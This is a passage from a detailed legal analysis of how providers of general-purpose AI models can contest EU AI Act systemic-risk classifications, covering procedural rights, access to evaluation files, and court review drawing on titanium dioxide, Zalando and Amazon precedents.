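A neutral tester helps most when each side suspects the other of bad faith, but one is hard to find. CAISI has the skills, but NIST's announcement of its 2025 DeepSeek evaluation quoted the US Commerce Secretary, Howard Lutnick, as saying that "American AI dominates". After that, a Chinese developer would be unlikely to accept CAISI as impartial, and an American developer's competitors might object too. Two institutes working together, as the British and American ones did on Kimi K3, would be somewhat better. Private evaluators often work for the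 developers they would have to judge. A third tester also only adds another score to the dispute unless the parties tell it which set-ups to compare.

A snapshot and sealed disclosure should settle most disputes, because many causes of a discrepancy show up in the transcripts. The parties should hold the joint re-test only if the remaining gap is large enough to change the classification. If nobody can explain the gap, the outcome depends on the burden of proof, and a party that refused a reasonable check will find it harder to persuade a court that its figure is reliable.

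### What the AI Office's workshops have proposed

The AI Office also faces a shortage of trusted testers. At an online workshop on 15 July 2026, it presented experts from 19 organisations with a proposal for scoring external evaluators on their qualifications and independence. Evaluators should know the subject they test, have the necessary evaluation skills, and be free from the provider's managerial, financial or operational influence, according to the European Commission's *Requirements for qualified independent external evaluators of General-Purpose AI models* page. Participants asked for clarifications and suggested criteria for financial and management independence. The Office published its responses on 21 October and said its views might still change.

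The proposal concerns evaluators who help providers meet their Article 55 duties, so it doesn't bind the Commission when it appoints its own experts. It could still help in a dispute, because the Commission would have trouble dismissing results as the work of an unqualified or biased evaluator if that evaluator had scored highly under the Office's own system. The system would also be a natural place to look for a neutral tester.

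The next workshop, planned for January 2027, is about embedded evaluators, outsiders who get employee-like access to a provider's internal models, systems, staff and documents over a long period. Martino Lena reports that Hungary has proposed something similar, placing EU safety teams inside the leading companies. An embedded evaluator could watch the provider's tests as they happen and would know which checkpoint, tools and prompts produced each score. That would remove much of the guesswork that followed the o3 results. But long cooperation may make the evaluator less independent.

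So far the AI Office has only asked questions about embedded evaluators. The European Commission's *Call for participants*, published on 27 November 2026, asks what access they should have, how the parties could resolve disputes about the scope of an assessment, and on what grounds a provider might redact or delay a report. It also raises the possibility of rotating individual evaluators and imposing cooling-off periods. The question about redaction matters most for a classification dispute, because the Commission can't rely on an outside evaluator's report if the provider can remove the settings that explain the score.

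## The right to be heard and access to the regulator's file

A provider can correct a faulty test result only if it sees the result before the Commission decides. How much it can see depends on the kind of decision. If the Commission intends to reject a rebuttal, it has promised to show the provider a draft decision and the file. For proceedings that may end in a fine, the Commission has adopted detailed rules on deadlines and confidential documents. It has published nothing comparable for designations under Annex XIII, so providers have to rely on more general law.

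### What the Charter guarantees

The most important part of that general law is Article 41 of the EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights (European Union, 2016). It requires EU institutions to hear a person before taking an individual measure that would adversely affect them. The institutions must also give people access to the documents collected on their case, known as their file, while respecting confidentiality and business secrets, and must give reasons for their decisions.

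Companies can rely on Article 41 too. The Commission has to respect these rights both when it rejects a rebuttal and when it designates a model, even where the AI Act doesn't mention them, because either decision leaves the provider with extra duties. But Article 41 sets no minimum time for a reply and no procedure for disclosing one company's secrets to another. It doesn't guarantee an oral hearing either, and a written exchange is normally enough.

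A provider may be able to ask for its file early. In *Ballmann v European Data Protection Board* (2025), a case about a privacy complaint, the General Court held that the right to be heard and the right of access to the file are separate, so a person can claim access without facing an adverse measure, according to Grant Thornton's *General Court of the European Union*. The campaign group NOYB had asked the Board for the complete file and then a hearing, according to Lexploria's copy of the judgment.

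By the same reasoning, a provider could ask to see its file even after the AI Office had closed an alert without acting on it. If the provider asked during an investigation, the Commission would probably answer that early disclosure could help the provider prepare for the tests. That is a good reason to delay access, but not to refuse it once the Commission has drafted a decision.

### When the Commission intends to reject a rebuttal

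Paragraph 36 of the European Commission's guidelines applies Article 41 to rebuttals. The provider receives the draft decision letter in advance and can comment on it. It also has a right to see its file, subject to confidentiality. The final decision must explain why the Commission accepted or rejected the provider's arguments. EU courts generally expect the Commission to follow its published guidelines unless it can justify departing from them.

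The guidelines don't specify how long the provider has to comment or who may read confidential documents. When filing its rebuttal, a provider should therefore ask the regulator to settle both points before drafting a decision.

Suppose the Commission sends the invented translation company in Copenhagen a draft rejection on 24 May 2027. The Commission's reasons are that the AI Office measured 61% on the programming benchmark where the company had reported 38%, and that the company hasn't properly explained its training data. The company should ask for the transcripts and settings behind the 61%. It should also answer the point about training data, even if it is sure the score is wrong, because either reason alone might be enough for a rejection.

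The company should also ask the Commission to confirm in writing that the letter contains every ground it intends to use. In the ByteDance case, the court excused the Commission's failure to raise a point in advance because the Commission's other reasons were sufficient. If the Commission adds a ground after the company has replied, the company should immediately ask for another chance to comment.

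### The rules for proceedings that may end in a fine

The European Commission's Implementing Regulation 2026/1755, which also governs its access to models for testing, is much more detailed. Before the Commission fines a provider under Article 101 of the AI Act, it must send the provider preliminary findings, a written account of the suspected breach. The provider then has at least 21 days to reply. It can request more time if it does so before the deadline and gives reasons. The Commission may ignore late submissions.

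The reply may not exceed 50 pages of at most 4,700 characters each, or roughly 39,000 words. Annexes don't count toward this limit if they contain only evidence and are proportionate in number and length. The provider can therefore put its test logs and question-by-question results in annexes and keep the 50 pages for argument.

The provider can see the file only on request and only after it has received the preliminary findings. Its own staff get the documents mentioned in the findings, with business secrets blacked out. The complete, unredacted file goes to a limited number of outside lawyers, economists and technical experts whom the provider has named in advance. They may not tell the provider what the confidential documents contain. Any of them who joins the provider or a competitor within three years of the end of the investigation must inform the Commission.

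Giving access only to outside advisers protects other companies' secrets, but it keeps the evidence from the provider's engineers, who know the model best. An outside expert who finds a suspicious setting in a test log may need those engineers to explain it. Within one week of getting access, the advisers can ask for a non-confidential version to show their client, or for access for additional outside advisers. The Commission may agree only in exceptional cases, if this is indispensable to the provider's defence. A provider that waits for the findings before looking for technical experts could lose much of its 21 days.

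In exceptional circumstances, the Commission may withhold a document even from the outside advisers, or show them a partly redacted version, if disclosure would harm the company that supplied it more than it would help the defence. It can also give them redacted documents to avoid a disproportionate delay or administrative burden. The right of access excludes correspondence and internal documents of the Commission, the scientific panel and national authorities, although the Commission may disclose whatever it needs to prove an infringement.

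### Why these rules do not cover classification

The procedural safeguards in Regulation 2026/1755 apply to proceedings that may lead to a fine under Article 101 of the AI Act, so they don't cover classification decisions under Article 52. The Commission had little choice, because it adopted the regulation under Articles 92(6) and 101(6) of the Act, which empower it to make rules on model evaluations and fines. It could still promise similar safeguards for classification decisions in its guidelines, as it has partly done for rebuttals.

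| | Rejected rebuttal | Designation under Annex XIII | Proceedings for a fine |
|---|---|---|---|
| Advance notice of the case | Draft decision letter | No specific rule beyond the right to be heard | Preliminary findings |
| Minimum time to reply | None in the guidelines | None in the guidelines | 21 days |
| Access to the file | Charter, confirmed in the guidelines | Charter | Detailed rules, after the preliminary findings |
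| Confidential documents | No set procedure | No set procedure | Named outside advisers |
| Page limit | None | None | 50 pages |

Oddly, a company suspected of hiding its model from the Commission can send experts to read the unredacted file, but a company that has broken no rule has no clear right to do so when the Commission designates its model.

A provider that failed to notify may face a designation and a fine over the same facts. If the Commission designates the model first, the provider may have to comment on the designation before the detailed rules on file access apply. The provider should therefore ask the Commission to handle both matters together. Regulation 2026/1755 allows documents from the file to be used in other administrative or court proceedings under the AI Act if those proceedings are related to the fine case. A dispute over whether the same model belongs in the class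 should qualify.

### What a provider facing designation can demand

The AI Act may give a provider a minimum period to reply. Its Article 94, reproduced in RGPD's *Procedural rights of economic operators of the general-purpose AI model*, extends the procedural rights in an older product-safety law to providers of general-purpose models, with the necessary changes. Those rights are in Article 18 of the European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2019/1020* (2019), which gives a company at least ten working days to comment before an authority takes a measure, decision or order. The authority must also state the exact grounds and tell the company what remedies it has and their deadlines.

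The better argument is that Article 94 applies to designations. The amended Article 88, as shown in Osborne Clarke's *AI Act Redline Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), requires the Commission to take the Article 94 guarantees into account when it supervises and enforces Chapter V, which contains Article 52. Article 18 also covers "any" decision. The Commission could object that Article 94 belongs to the Act's chapter on enforcement, while a designation only decides which rules apply. If a court accepted that objection, the provider would lose the ten-day minimum but keep its Charter right to comment before the decision.

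Under Article 18, an authority can skip the hearing if the matter is too urgent to wait. It must hear the company as soon as possible afterwards and promptly review the measure. The Commission would struggle to use this exception for an ordinary designation, because designation imposes duties that take time to carry out and doesn't stop a release. Its case would be stronger if a provider was about to publish a dangerous model's parameters.

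Ten working days is a short time to examine a technical case. A provider can ask for the 21 days that apply to fines and cite Article 13 of Regulation 2026/1755, which requires the Commission to consider the right to be heard whenever it sets a time limit under the AI Act, and lets it grant extensions. The article's wording isn't limited to fines, but the Commission could reply that the regulation as a whole covers only evaluations and fines.

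A provider that learns the Commission is considering a designation could make these demands in a single letter.

| Demand | Legal basis | Likely strength |
|---|---|---|
| The proposed grounds in writing before the decision | Charter, Article 41; AI Act, Article 94 | Strong |
| Ten working days to reply | AI Act, Article 94 | Good, but no court has tested it |
| 21 days or more | Comparison with the rules on fines | Reasonable to ask for, weak as a right |
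| The evidence on which the Commission relies | Charter, Article 41 | Strong, subject to confidentiality |
| Unredacted documents for outside experts | Comparison with the rules on fines | Uncertain, though it would answer most objections about secrecy |
| An oral hearing | None specific | Weak |
| Reasons and information about remedies in the final decision | Charter, Article 41; AI Act, Article 94 | Strong |

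The letter should explain why each document matters. A request for the time limits and transcripts of the 40 tasks that the model failed by running out of time is much harder to refuse than a request for "all evaluation records", because the Commission would have to explain why the provider doesn't need those records to answer the Commission's case.

### Whether the provider may see the panel's alert

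The European Commission's regulation on the scientific panel doesn't require anyone to tell a provider about a qualified alert. The provider's first sign of one may be a request for information, which must state its legal basis and purpose. The provider should then ask whether there is an alert and, if there is, request a copy.

The provider probably can't get a copy of an alert by arguing that the panel has to publish it. The panel's secretariat must publish "opinions or recommendations", unless this would reveal trade secrets, other confidential business information or the EU's strategic interests. An alert can be read as an opinion that a model is risky, but the regulation deals with alerts in a separate chapter and requires a secure channel for sending them.

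The provider has a better argument under the Charter. If the Commission uses facts from an alert against the provider, the provider has to know them to respond. The Commission could point out that a company has no right to the panel's correspondence and internal documents even in proceedings for a fine. But those exclusions come from an implementing regulation that doesn't govern designation, and such a regulation can't override the Charter.

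The most likely outcome is a compromise in which the provider would get the facts, test results and reasoning the Commission relies on, but not the panel's drafts, emails or individual votes. The provider could still ask for confirmation that a majority of the panel supported the alert. If the AI Office had repeated all the tests and cited only its own results, the provider would have a weaker claim to see the alert, because the decision would no longer depend on it.

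A provider that finds a factual error in an alert should tell the AI Office immediately, because the panel can correct or withdraw an alert after sending it. If at least three members ask, the panel may also hold a thematic hearing with stakeholders to gather evidence, and its secretariat must publish the participants and conclusions. A provider that follows these hearings may learn of the panel's concerns before the panel sends an alert.

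### Whether it may see rival companies' scores

A finding that a model matches the most advanced models depends as much on those models' results as on the model's own. The provider's right to see the other models' results probably depends on where the Commission got them.

Published scores raise no confidentiality problem, and neither do scores the Commission obtained by testing a rival's public service, unless the test questions are secret. A score from a rival's confidential documentation is more difficult, especially if the model is unreleased, because the rival can fairly object that disclosing the score would reveal how far its research has progressed.

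In proceedings for a fine, the provider's outside experts could normally read such a document in full. The Commission could show the score to the provider itself if it concluded that the score wasn't confidential or that an overriding interest justified disclosure. It would first have to give the rival a week to object. If the rival objected, the Commission could still order disclosure in a reasoned decision, but would have to wait at least another week before disclosing the score. A company that voluntarily supplies documents for such proceedings agrees to access under these rules.

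For a designation, the provider should propose the same arrangement or ask for less sensitive data. Suppose the draft decision states that the provider's model scored 74% on 200 tasks and three leading models scored 78% to 82%. The Commission could supply a 200-row table showing whether each model completed each task, with the rivals labelled A, B and C. The provider could then calculate whether chance might explain the gaps, but it would learn nothing about how its rivals built their models. It would also need the test settings and approximate release dates to check that the comparison was fair and the models were current. An outside expert could confirm the identities of models A, B and C.

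If the rivals refuse even that, the Commission can test their public models itself and disclose the results. A designation based on figures that neither the provider nor its experts have seen would be hard to defend, because the provider had no chance to comment on half of the comparison.

A competitor's experts may get to see the provider's own documents in the same way, so the provider should mark its business secrets when it files them. In proceedings for a fine, the Commission can treat information as non-confidential if its owner doesn't mark it when asked.

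### What the consultation changed

The Commission published a draft of Regulation 2026/1755 on 12 March 2026 and accepted comments until 9 April. CMS's *European Commission Proposes Implementing Regulation for AI Act Enforcement Proceedings* (2026) described the defence rights in the draft as "tightly structured". The software industry group BSA (2026) called for stronger safeguards for confidentiality and due process.

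CCIA Europe, a trade association of technology companies, made the most detailed industry requests in its *Consultation on detailed arrangements on GPAI model evaluations and proceedings* (2026). From civil society, the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works on large-scale risks from AI, set out its position in *Feedback on the Draft Implementing Regulation on Evaluations and Enforcement Proceedings* (Uuk, 2026). The table compares both organizations' requests with the draft, which PPC Land (2026) quoted at length, and with the final text.

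| Issue | Draft | Request | Final text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time to answer preliminary findings | At least 14 days | CCIA Europe: at least four weeks, and up to two months in complex cases | At least 21 days |
| Length of the answer | 50 pages | CCIA Europe: a waiver for well-reasoned requests | 50 pages, no waiver |
| Time to object to disclosure of secrets | One week | CCIA Europe: extensions for large or complex sets of documents | One week |
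| Objections to an expert | No procedure | CCIA Europe: a formal right to object | Written observations, but no veto |
| Experts' interests | No declaration required | Uuk: public declarations covering three years | Declaration required, with no express duty to publish it |
| Reopening closed proceedings | "At any time" | CCIA Europe: only for significant new evidence | Those words are gone, but the list of grounds is still open-ended |
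| Urgent measures before proceedings open | Allowed | CCIA Europe: delete them, or at least hear the provider first; Uuk: allow them during proceedings too | Essentially unchanged |
| Identity of companies that complain | No specific protection | Uuk: confidential by default | No specific protection |
| Public summaries of evaluations | None | Uuk: publish them with trade secrets removed | None |

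The final regulation gives industry part of the extra time it wanted. The added week for replies is useful, but 21 days is still less than CCIA Europe's minimum for even a simple case. Both sides got part of what they wanted on experts. Uuk also asked for a formal way for researchers and civil society groups to submit evidence during proceedings, but the regulation doesn't include one.

CCIA Europe wanted providers to have a better chance to defend themselves, but it also wanted unredacted files shared only on a need-to-know basis. Companies' interests conflict because a member of the association may be the accused company in one case and the owner of the confidential evidence in another. If a provider asks for its rivals' scores, those rivals will probably repeat the association's arguments against disclosure.

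Neither CCIA Europe's requests nor Uuk's seven recommendations would have extended the safeguards to classification decisions. Both were responses to a draft about evaluations and fines, so the omission doesn't mean that CCIA Europe or Uuk thought designated providers needed less protection.

### The separate draft on AI systems

On 12 October 2026 the Commission published another draft regulation, which is easy to confuse with Regulation 2026/1755 because its rules on file access are similar. The draft applies to AI systems, the finished products built on models, if the provider also developed the underlying model or if the system forms part of a very large online platform or search engine (Rijo, 2026, *EU draft lets AI Office restart 5-year fining clock*). The Commission took comments until 9 November and planned to adopt the draft by the end of the year.

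The Future of Life Institute's *Feedback on the Draft Implementing Regulation on AI Office Enforcement Proceedings* (2026) broadly supported the rules on file access but asked for better protection for third parties that give the Commission information. The draft regulation implements Articles 75c and 75d of the AI Act, so it wouldn't fill the gap for designations under Article 52. If a company makes both a chatbot and its model, the new rules could apply to proceedings over the chatbot, but the company would still have to rely on the Charter and Article 94 in a dispute about the model's classification.

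## Challenging the decision in the EU courts

If the Commission still classifies a model after hearing the provider's objections, the provider can bring an action for annulment under Article 263 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union. The General Court, which hears the case first, can annul the decision but can't substitute its own, so a provider can win without getting a ruling that its model is outside the class. No EU court appears to have decided such a case about an AI model. The closest precedents concern a white pigment and the user numbers of online platforms.

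### Which acts a court will review

A company can challenge an act if it is binding and changes the company's legal position.

| Act | Can the provider challenge it? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Designation under Article 52(1) or 52(4) of the AI Act | Yes | It imposes or confirms the extra duties |
| Rejected rebuttal | Yes | It is the Commission's final refusal to take the model out of the class |
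| Qualified alert, draft decision letter or preliminary findings | No | They only prepare a decision, though the provider can attack their flaws when it sues over the final one |
| The Commission's guidelines | Probably not | They do not bind providers |
| The Commission's failure to decide on a rebuttal | Yes, but by a different action | There is no decision to annul |

In the best-known recent attempt to challenge guidelines directly, the Polish fertiliser group Grupa Azoty and other companies sued over Commission guidelines on state aid linked to emissions trading. An Advocate General advised the Court of Justice that they had no standing, and the Court dismissed their appeals in July 2023. Van Calster's *The Advocate General's Opinion in Grupa Azoty once again exposes a significant deficiency* criticised that advice for leaving a gap in judicial protection. Being unable to challenge guidelines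 directly would harm an AI provider less than it harmed those companies, because the provider can wait for a decision about its own model and then argue that the Commission relied on guidelines based on a wrong reading of the Act.

A provider can sue only if there is a decision to challenge. A model above the compute threshold enters the systemic-risk class automatically, so a provider that notifies the Commission without filing a rebuttal may have nothing to challenge. It might first be able to argue that the model never belonged in the class when the Commission fines it for neglecting the Article 55 duties. A provider that received a designation and did not sue in time can't make that argument, because the designation has become final. Filing a rebuttal has some value even if it is likely to fail, because the provider can challenge the rejection in court.

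If the Commission takes too long to decide on a rebuttal, the provider can formally call on it to act under Article 265 of the Treaty. If the Commission hasn't taken a position within two months of that request, the provider has two more months to sue for failure to act. Since the Act sets no deadline for the decision, the provider would have to persuade the court that the delay was unreasonable. The most it could win is a declaration that the Commission should have decided.

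### Who may sue, and by when

The provider can sue because the decision is addressed to it. Anyone else has to show that the decision concerns them directly and individually, which is difficult. A company that built a product on the model would usually fail, because the designation puts duties on the provider and affects the company only indirectly. A competitor contesting an exemption may have a better chance. The General Court ruled on the substance of Opera's challenge to the decision not to designate Microsoft's Edge browser, although Opera lost.

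Outsiders can also intervene to support one side. According to eucrim's *Case T-348/23*, a German e-commerce association supported the online shop Zalando in challenging its designation under platform law, while the European Parliament, the Council and a digital-rights institute supported the Commission. An open-source foundation or an AI safety group could likewise ask to intervene in a dispute about a model.

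The provider has two months from notification of the decision to file its challenge, plus a fixed ten days that the court's rules add for distance. If the hypothetical Copenhagen company receives its rejection on 14 June 2027, it must file by the end of 24 August. The court's summer break doesn't extend the deadline, and judges almost never excuse a late filing.

The application has to contain every argument, because the provider can add new ones later only if new facts or points of law emerge during the case. Each argument also has to be clear enough for the other side to answer. When Amazon challenged its designation as a very large platform, the Council tried to have Amazon's main argument thrown out as contradictory. The attempt failed only because the application had stated several times which provision Amazon was attacking. A provider should therefore start drafting its application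 when it receives the draft decision.

### The grounds

Article 263 allows a challenge on four grounds. The first is lack of competence, for example if the Commission used guidelines to set a threshold that only a delegated act can set. The second is breach of an essential procedural requirement, such as relying on a test result that the provider never had a chance to answer. The provider must usually show that being heard might have changed the outcome, so it should explain exactly what it would have said about that result.

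Most disputes about capability will fall under the third ground, infringement of the Treaties or of any rule of law relating to their application. This covers both misreadings of the AI Act and errors in assessing the evidence. The fourth ground is misuse of powers, where an institution uses a power for a purpose other than the one it was given for. A provider that suspects the Commission designated its model to gain leverage in a trade dispute, for example, would need objective evidence of that motive, and such claims rarely succeed.

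Judges assess the decision on the facts and law as they stood when the Commission adopted it. A test that the provider runs a year later helps only if it reveals something the Commission should have noticed at the time. If the model has merely fallen behind newer ones since then, the provider has to request a reassessment instead.

### What a provider gains by winning

Annulment makes the decision void from the start, and Article 266 of the Treaty requires the Commission to comply with the judgment. How much the provider gains depends on the kind of decision.

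| Annulled decision | The model's position afterwards |
|---|---|
| Designation on the Annex XIII criteria | Outside the class until the Commission adopts a valid new decision |
| Rejected rebuttal | Still presumed to be in the class, while the Commission considers the rebuttal again |
| Designation of an un-notified model | Outside the class if the court found that its compute was below the threshold, but still inside if the Commission only made a procedural mistake |

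A provider that gets the rejection of its rebuttal annulled still has the extra duties, because the compute presumption comes from the Act itself. The court can't order the Commission to accept the provider's arguments, but it can decide points that leave little room to reject them again, because the Commission must also respect the reasoning behind the annulment. A ruling on the evidence is therefore more useful to the provider than one on, say, a missing opportunity to comment.

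Annulment doesn't bring the provider compensation. The provider must bring a separate claim and prove that the Commission's breach was sufficiently serious and caused the loss. An error in a difficult technical judgement will rarely be serious enough.

Article 101(5) of the AI Act gives the court unlimited jurisdiction over fines, so the judges can set the amount themselves. If the Commission fined a provider €12 million for failing to assess its model's risks, the court could cancel, reduce or increase the fine. This power covers only the amount, so the finding that the provider broke the Act is subject to ordinary review. The provider also can't use a challenge to the fine to reopen a designation it left unchallenged.

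The losing side has another two months and ten days to appeal to the Court of Justice, but only on points of law. The appeal judges do not reweigh test results unless the General Court plainly distorted them, so the General Court is probably the only court that will look at evaluation transcripts.

### How closely judges examine technical findings

The General Court decides questions of law for itself, including what "the most advanced" models are, whether a protein-design model can be general-purpose, and whether the Act permits the "manifestly" test in the guidelines. It also fully reviews plain facts, such as how many chips a provider used and for how long. For complex technical assessments, it checks only whether the Commission made a manifest error. Traditionally, the applicant must provide evidence that makes the Commission's assessment implausible. Showing that another competent evaluator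 would have reached a different conclusion isn't enough.

The Court of Justice made this test more demanding for the Commission in *Commission v Tetra Laval* (C-12/03 P) in 2005. Tetra Laval, which dominated the market for drinks cartons, had bought Sidel, a maker of machines for plastic bottles. The Commission prohibited the merger because it predicted that Tetra would use its strength in cartons to win over customers switching to plastic. The General Court annulled the prohibition, and the Commission appealed, arguing that the judges had examined its economic forecasts too closely. The Court of Justice upheld the annulment. It accepted that the Commission has some discretion in economic matters but required judges to check the quality of the evidence behind the Commission's conclusions.

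Those checks translate easily to a model evaluation.

| What judges check | Example for a score of 74% on 200 tasks |
|---|---|
| Whether the evidence is accurate | Did the model really complete 148 tasks? |
| Whether it is reliable | Would the same test give a similar score if repeated, and did the grader mark correctly? |
| Whether it is consistent | Does the figure agree with the AI Office's other tests of the same model? |
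| Whether it is complete | Did the Commission know what the leading models score under the same conditions? |
| Whether it can support the conclusion | Does skill at programming show that the model's capabilities are equivalent to those of the best general-purpose models? |

A provider that challenges a rejected rebuttal faces two demanding tests. The Commission considers whether the provider's arguments manifestly call the compute presumption into question, and the court may then consider only whether the Commission made a manifest error in finding that they do not. A provider with good but debatable evidence can therefore lose at both stages without anyone deciding that its model is as capable as the leading models. Under Annex XIII, the Commission itself has to justify the designation, so the court has more to review.

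### The titanium dioxide litigation

The most useful case on scientific evidence is the General Court of the European Union's *CWS Powder Coatings GmbH v European Commission* (2022), which concerns titanium dioxide, a white pigment found in paint, medicines, food and toys. In May 2016, a French health agency proposed that the EU classify the pigment as a presumed carcinogen when inhaled. In September 2017, the Committee for Risk Assessment, a group of experts at the European Chemicals Agency, supported a weaker classification as a suspected carcinogen. The Commission followed the committee's opinion in a regulation dated 4 October 2019, applying the classification to powders in which at least 1% of the particles measure 10 micrometres or less. Manufacturers, importers and users of the pigment sued.

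The committee had relied mainly on one study, in which animals that inhaled the powder developed lung tumours. If the animals had inhaled so much dust that their lungs could no longer clear it, the tumours might have come from this overload and would have proved little about titanium dioxide. To rule that out, the committee had to estimate how much space the dust took up in the lungs:

volume of dust = mass of dust / density of dust

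It used the density of single particles. But extremely small particles, like those in the study, stick together in clumps that are less dense than single particles. If the clumps were half as dense, the same mass of dust would take up twice the volume, and a dose that looked acceptable might have overloaded the lungs.

The General Court annulled the classification on 23 November 2022. As the Court of Justice of the European Union's *The General Court annuls the Commission Delegated Regulation of 2019* (2022) explains, the judges found that the committee had not considered all relevant factors, which made its finding of an acceptable overload implausible. The Commission had made the same manifest error by adopting the committee's opinion. The court also held that the law allows this classification only for substances with an intrinsic property of causing cancer, whereas the danger here arose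 only from particles of a certain form and size, in quantities large enough to overload the lungs.

France and the Commission appealed. Mondaq's *Titanium Dioxide* reports that Advocate General Tamara Ćapeta advised the Court of Justice in February 2025 to overturn the annulment. She thought the General Court had simply disagreed with the experts about how to assess the factors.

On 1 August 2025 the Court of Justice partly agreed with her but dismissed the appeals. According to *The Court of Justice upholds the annulment of the classification of titanium dioxide* (Court of Justice of the European Union, 2025), the General Court had exceeded the limits of its review by deciding for itself whether the committee's density value was appropriate, a question that called for a scientific assessment. The annulment still stood because the General Court was entitled to find that the committee had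 failed to consider all the relevant factors when it assessed the study. The Court of Justice did not rule on intrinsic properties, since the General Court had discussed them only for completeness.

So judges may find that experts failed to consider clumping, but they may not choose the density the experts should have used. The campaign group foodwatch, in *EU court overturns titanium dioxide classification*, called the result contradictory and warned that it could encourage more industry challenges. The legal scholar Antoine Bailleux sees the distinction as a sign that the Court is reluctant to carry out a genuine review for manifest error. The distinction is hard to draw because a judge has to understand some of the science to know that clumping is relevant. It is easiest to apply when both sides accept that a factor exists and know whether it raises or lowers the result.

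### A designation that rests on one disputed evaluation

That condition often holds for AI evaluations. Suppose the Commission uses Annex XIII to designate the model from the earlier example of 200 programming tasks, mainly because its score of 74% is within ten points of the leaders' 80%. The Commission tested the model with a large token limit but took the leaders' scores from reports by their developers, who used a much smaller limit. The provider pointed this out before the decision and submitted a run in which a leading model scored 93% with the larger limit, but the Commission didn't mention the issue in its decision.

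This closely resembles the titanium dioxide case. The Commission ignored the token limit, which affects the comparison as clumping affected the lung volume. A court could annul the designation without deciding what the right limit is. The provider's chances would depend considerably on how it framed its objection.

| Provider's argument | Likely response of the court |
|---|---|
| "The Commission never considered the different token limits" | Probably succeeds if the difference could have changed the result |
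| "The Commission considered the limits but gave them too little weight" | Fails unless the Commission's explanation is implausible |
| "The Commission should have used another benchmark" | Usually fails, because choosing a benchmark is a technical judgement |
| "The transcripts show 124 correct answers, not 148" | Succeeds if true, because judges check facts fully |
| "One evaluation can never be enough" | Fails by itself, because the Court of Justice accepted that one study can carry decisive weight |
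| "The mistake came from the Commission's outside expert" | Helps the provider, because the Commission becomes responsible for an expert opinion it adopts |

The Commission can defend its decision by calculating the result under both limits. If the leaders scored 82% with the larger limit, the contested model would still be within ten points, and the omission would not have changed the outcome. If they scored 93%, the Commission would need another basis for its decision. When a regulator writes a paragraph on each factor the provider raised, and gives the recalculated figure where it can, most of the remaining dispute concerns questions on which judges defer to it.

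For the same reason, a provider should raise the factor before the decision. If it first did so in court, the Commission would answer that nobody can be expected to investigate every conceivable setting of every test. The provider would have a stronger reply if the setting was recorded in Commission logs that the provider had never seen.

There are two reasons not to rely too heavily on this precedent. First, chemicals law expressly requires reliable and acceptable studies. The AI Act does not, although Article 51 calls for "appropriate technical tools and methodologies" and *Tetra Laval* requires reliable evidence in any case. Second, the titanium dioxide classification depended on one decisive study, whereas an Annex XIII designation may rest on several criteria. If one score is faulty, the Commission will argue that the other criteria are sufficient, as it successfully did in *ByteDance*.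 But the Commission weighs the criteria together, so a court can't easily tell whether the conclusion would have been the same without that score, unless the decision explains that the remaining criteria would have been enough alone.

A provider might also rely on the General Court's point about intrinsic properties, but the argument is weak. If a model reaches 74% only with elaborate software that the Commission's testers wrote, the provider could argue that the score is a property of the test set-up. However, the Court of Justice left the General Court's point open, Ćapeta disagreed with it, and Annex XIII expressly counts the tools a model can use.

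### Designation by numbers: Zalando and Amazon

The Digital Services Act (DSA), a 2022 EU law on online services, imposes extra duties on platforms with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU, about 10% of the population. The Commission designates these platforms individually, as it does AI models. In April 2023 it designated the online shops of Zalando and Amazon, and both companies sued.

Zalando contested the Commission's count of its users. It sells its own goods but also lets other sellers use its site, and only the second activity makes it an online platform. The Commission counted all of the site's 83 million users, while Zalando put the relevant number at about 30 million, based on the value of the other sellers' sales. On 3 September 2025 the General Court ruled for the Commission. *The General Court dismisses Zalando's appeal against the designation of its eponymous platform*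 (Court of Justice of the European Union, 2025) explains that Zalando could not tell which of its users had seen information from other sellers, so the Commission could treat all of them as having seen it. For example, products that both Zalando and another company sold had a single page, and customers learned who the seller was only after choosing a size.

Gouache Avocats' *Presumption of exposure to third-party content for the classification as a major online platform* describes this as a presumption against the company that holds the data. An AI provider could face the same problem with the user numbers in Annex XIII. Suppose 40 million people use its chatbot, which sends easy questions to a small model and hard ones to the large model that the Commission wants to designate. If the provider's logs don't show who reached the large model, the Commission could count all 40 million. The same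 could apply to compute if a provider can't separate a training run from the failed experiments it is allowed to exclude. A provider should keep these records from the start, because an estimate based on other data, such as the sales data Zalando used, may not be accepted.

Zalando appealed on 13 November 2025, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Zalando filed appeal before Court of Justice of the European Union*. Foo quotes Zalando's complaint that the General Court's interpretation of third-party content was "overly broad and incorrect".

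Amazon accepted that it had more than 45 million users and instead challenged the law itself. A company can't normally challenge an EU law directly, but Article 277 of the Treaty allows it to argue, while contesting a decision, that the law behind the decision is invalid. In *Amazon EU Sàrl v European Commission* (2025), the General Court of the European Union allowed Amazon to make this argument because the designation directly applied the 45 million threshold, and so would be invalid if the threshold were unlawful.

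The General Court also agreed with Amazon that the extra duties interfere with its freedom to conduct a business, a right under Article 16 of the Charter, because they can be costly and technically difficult. But it found the interference justified. Legislators have broad discretion in such matters, and only a manifestly inappropriate measure is unlawful. Amazon therefore had to do more than show that a less burdensome rule was possible, such as the qualitative criteria or rebuttable presumption it had suggested. The court accepted the Commission's reasons for rejecting qualitative criteria before it proposed the law, which were that a case-by-case approach would be slower, costlier and less certain.

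An AI provider could use Article 277 to argue that 10^25 operations is an arbitrary threshold. It would have a harder time than Amazon, because the AI Act already contains a rebuttable presumption of the kind Amazon asked for. Its best argument would be that the threshold has become outdated, but judges generally assess a law on what legislators knew when they adopted it. The Act also leaves updates to the Commission. A member state that wants a higher figure could sue the Commission for failing to update it. Sweden won a similar case in 2015 over the Commission's delay in setting criteria for hormone-disrupting chemicals, but the law in that case set a deadline, while the AI Act requires an update only "when necessary".

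Two other parts of the Amazon judgment matter for AI providers. Amazon argued that online shops can't cause systemic risks because, unlike banks, they don't form an interconnected system. The judges replied that the DSA is concerned with risks to society as a whole. Amazon also pointed out that its terms ban deceptive and political advertising, but the judges took the ban as a sign that people might try to place such advertising on its site. A provider that describes its safeguards against biological misuse in detail may likewise help the Commission prove that the risk exists.

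Amazon has appealed, as Tar (2026) reports in *Amazon appeals EU court ruling upholding most stringent digital law obligations*. The Commission won but has also appealed because, according to MLex's *Amazon ruling over Digital Services Act obligations challenged by EU Commission* (2026), it thinks the judges should not have let Amazon use Article 277 against certain provisions. If the Commission succeeds, an AI provider might still be able to challenge the compute threshold when it contests its classification, but might have to wait until it is fined to challenge the Article 55 duties.

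### The supervisory-fee cases

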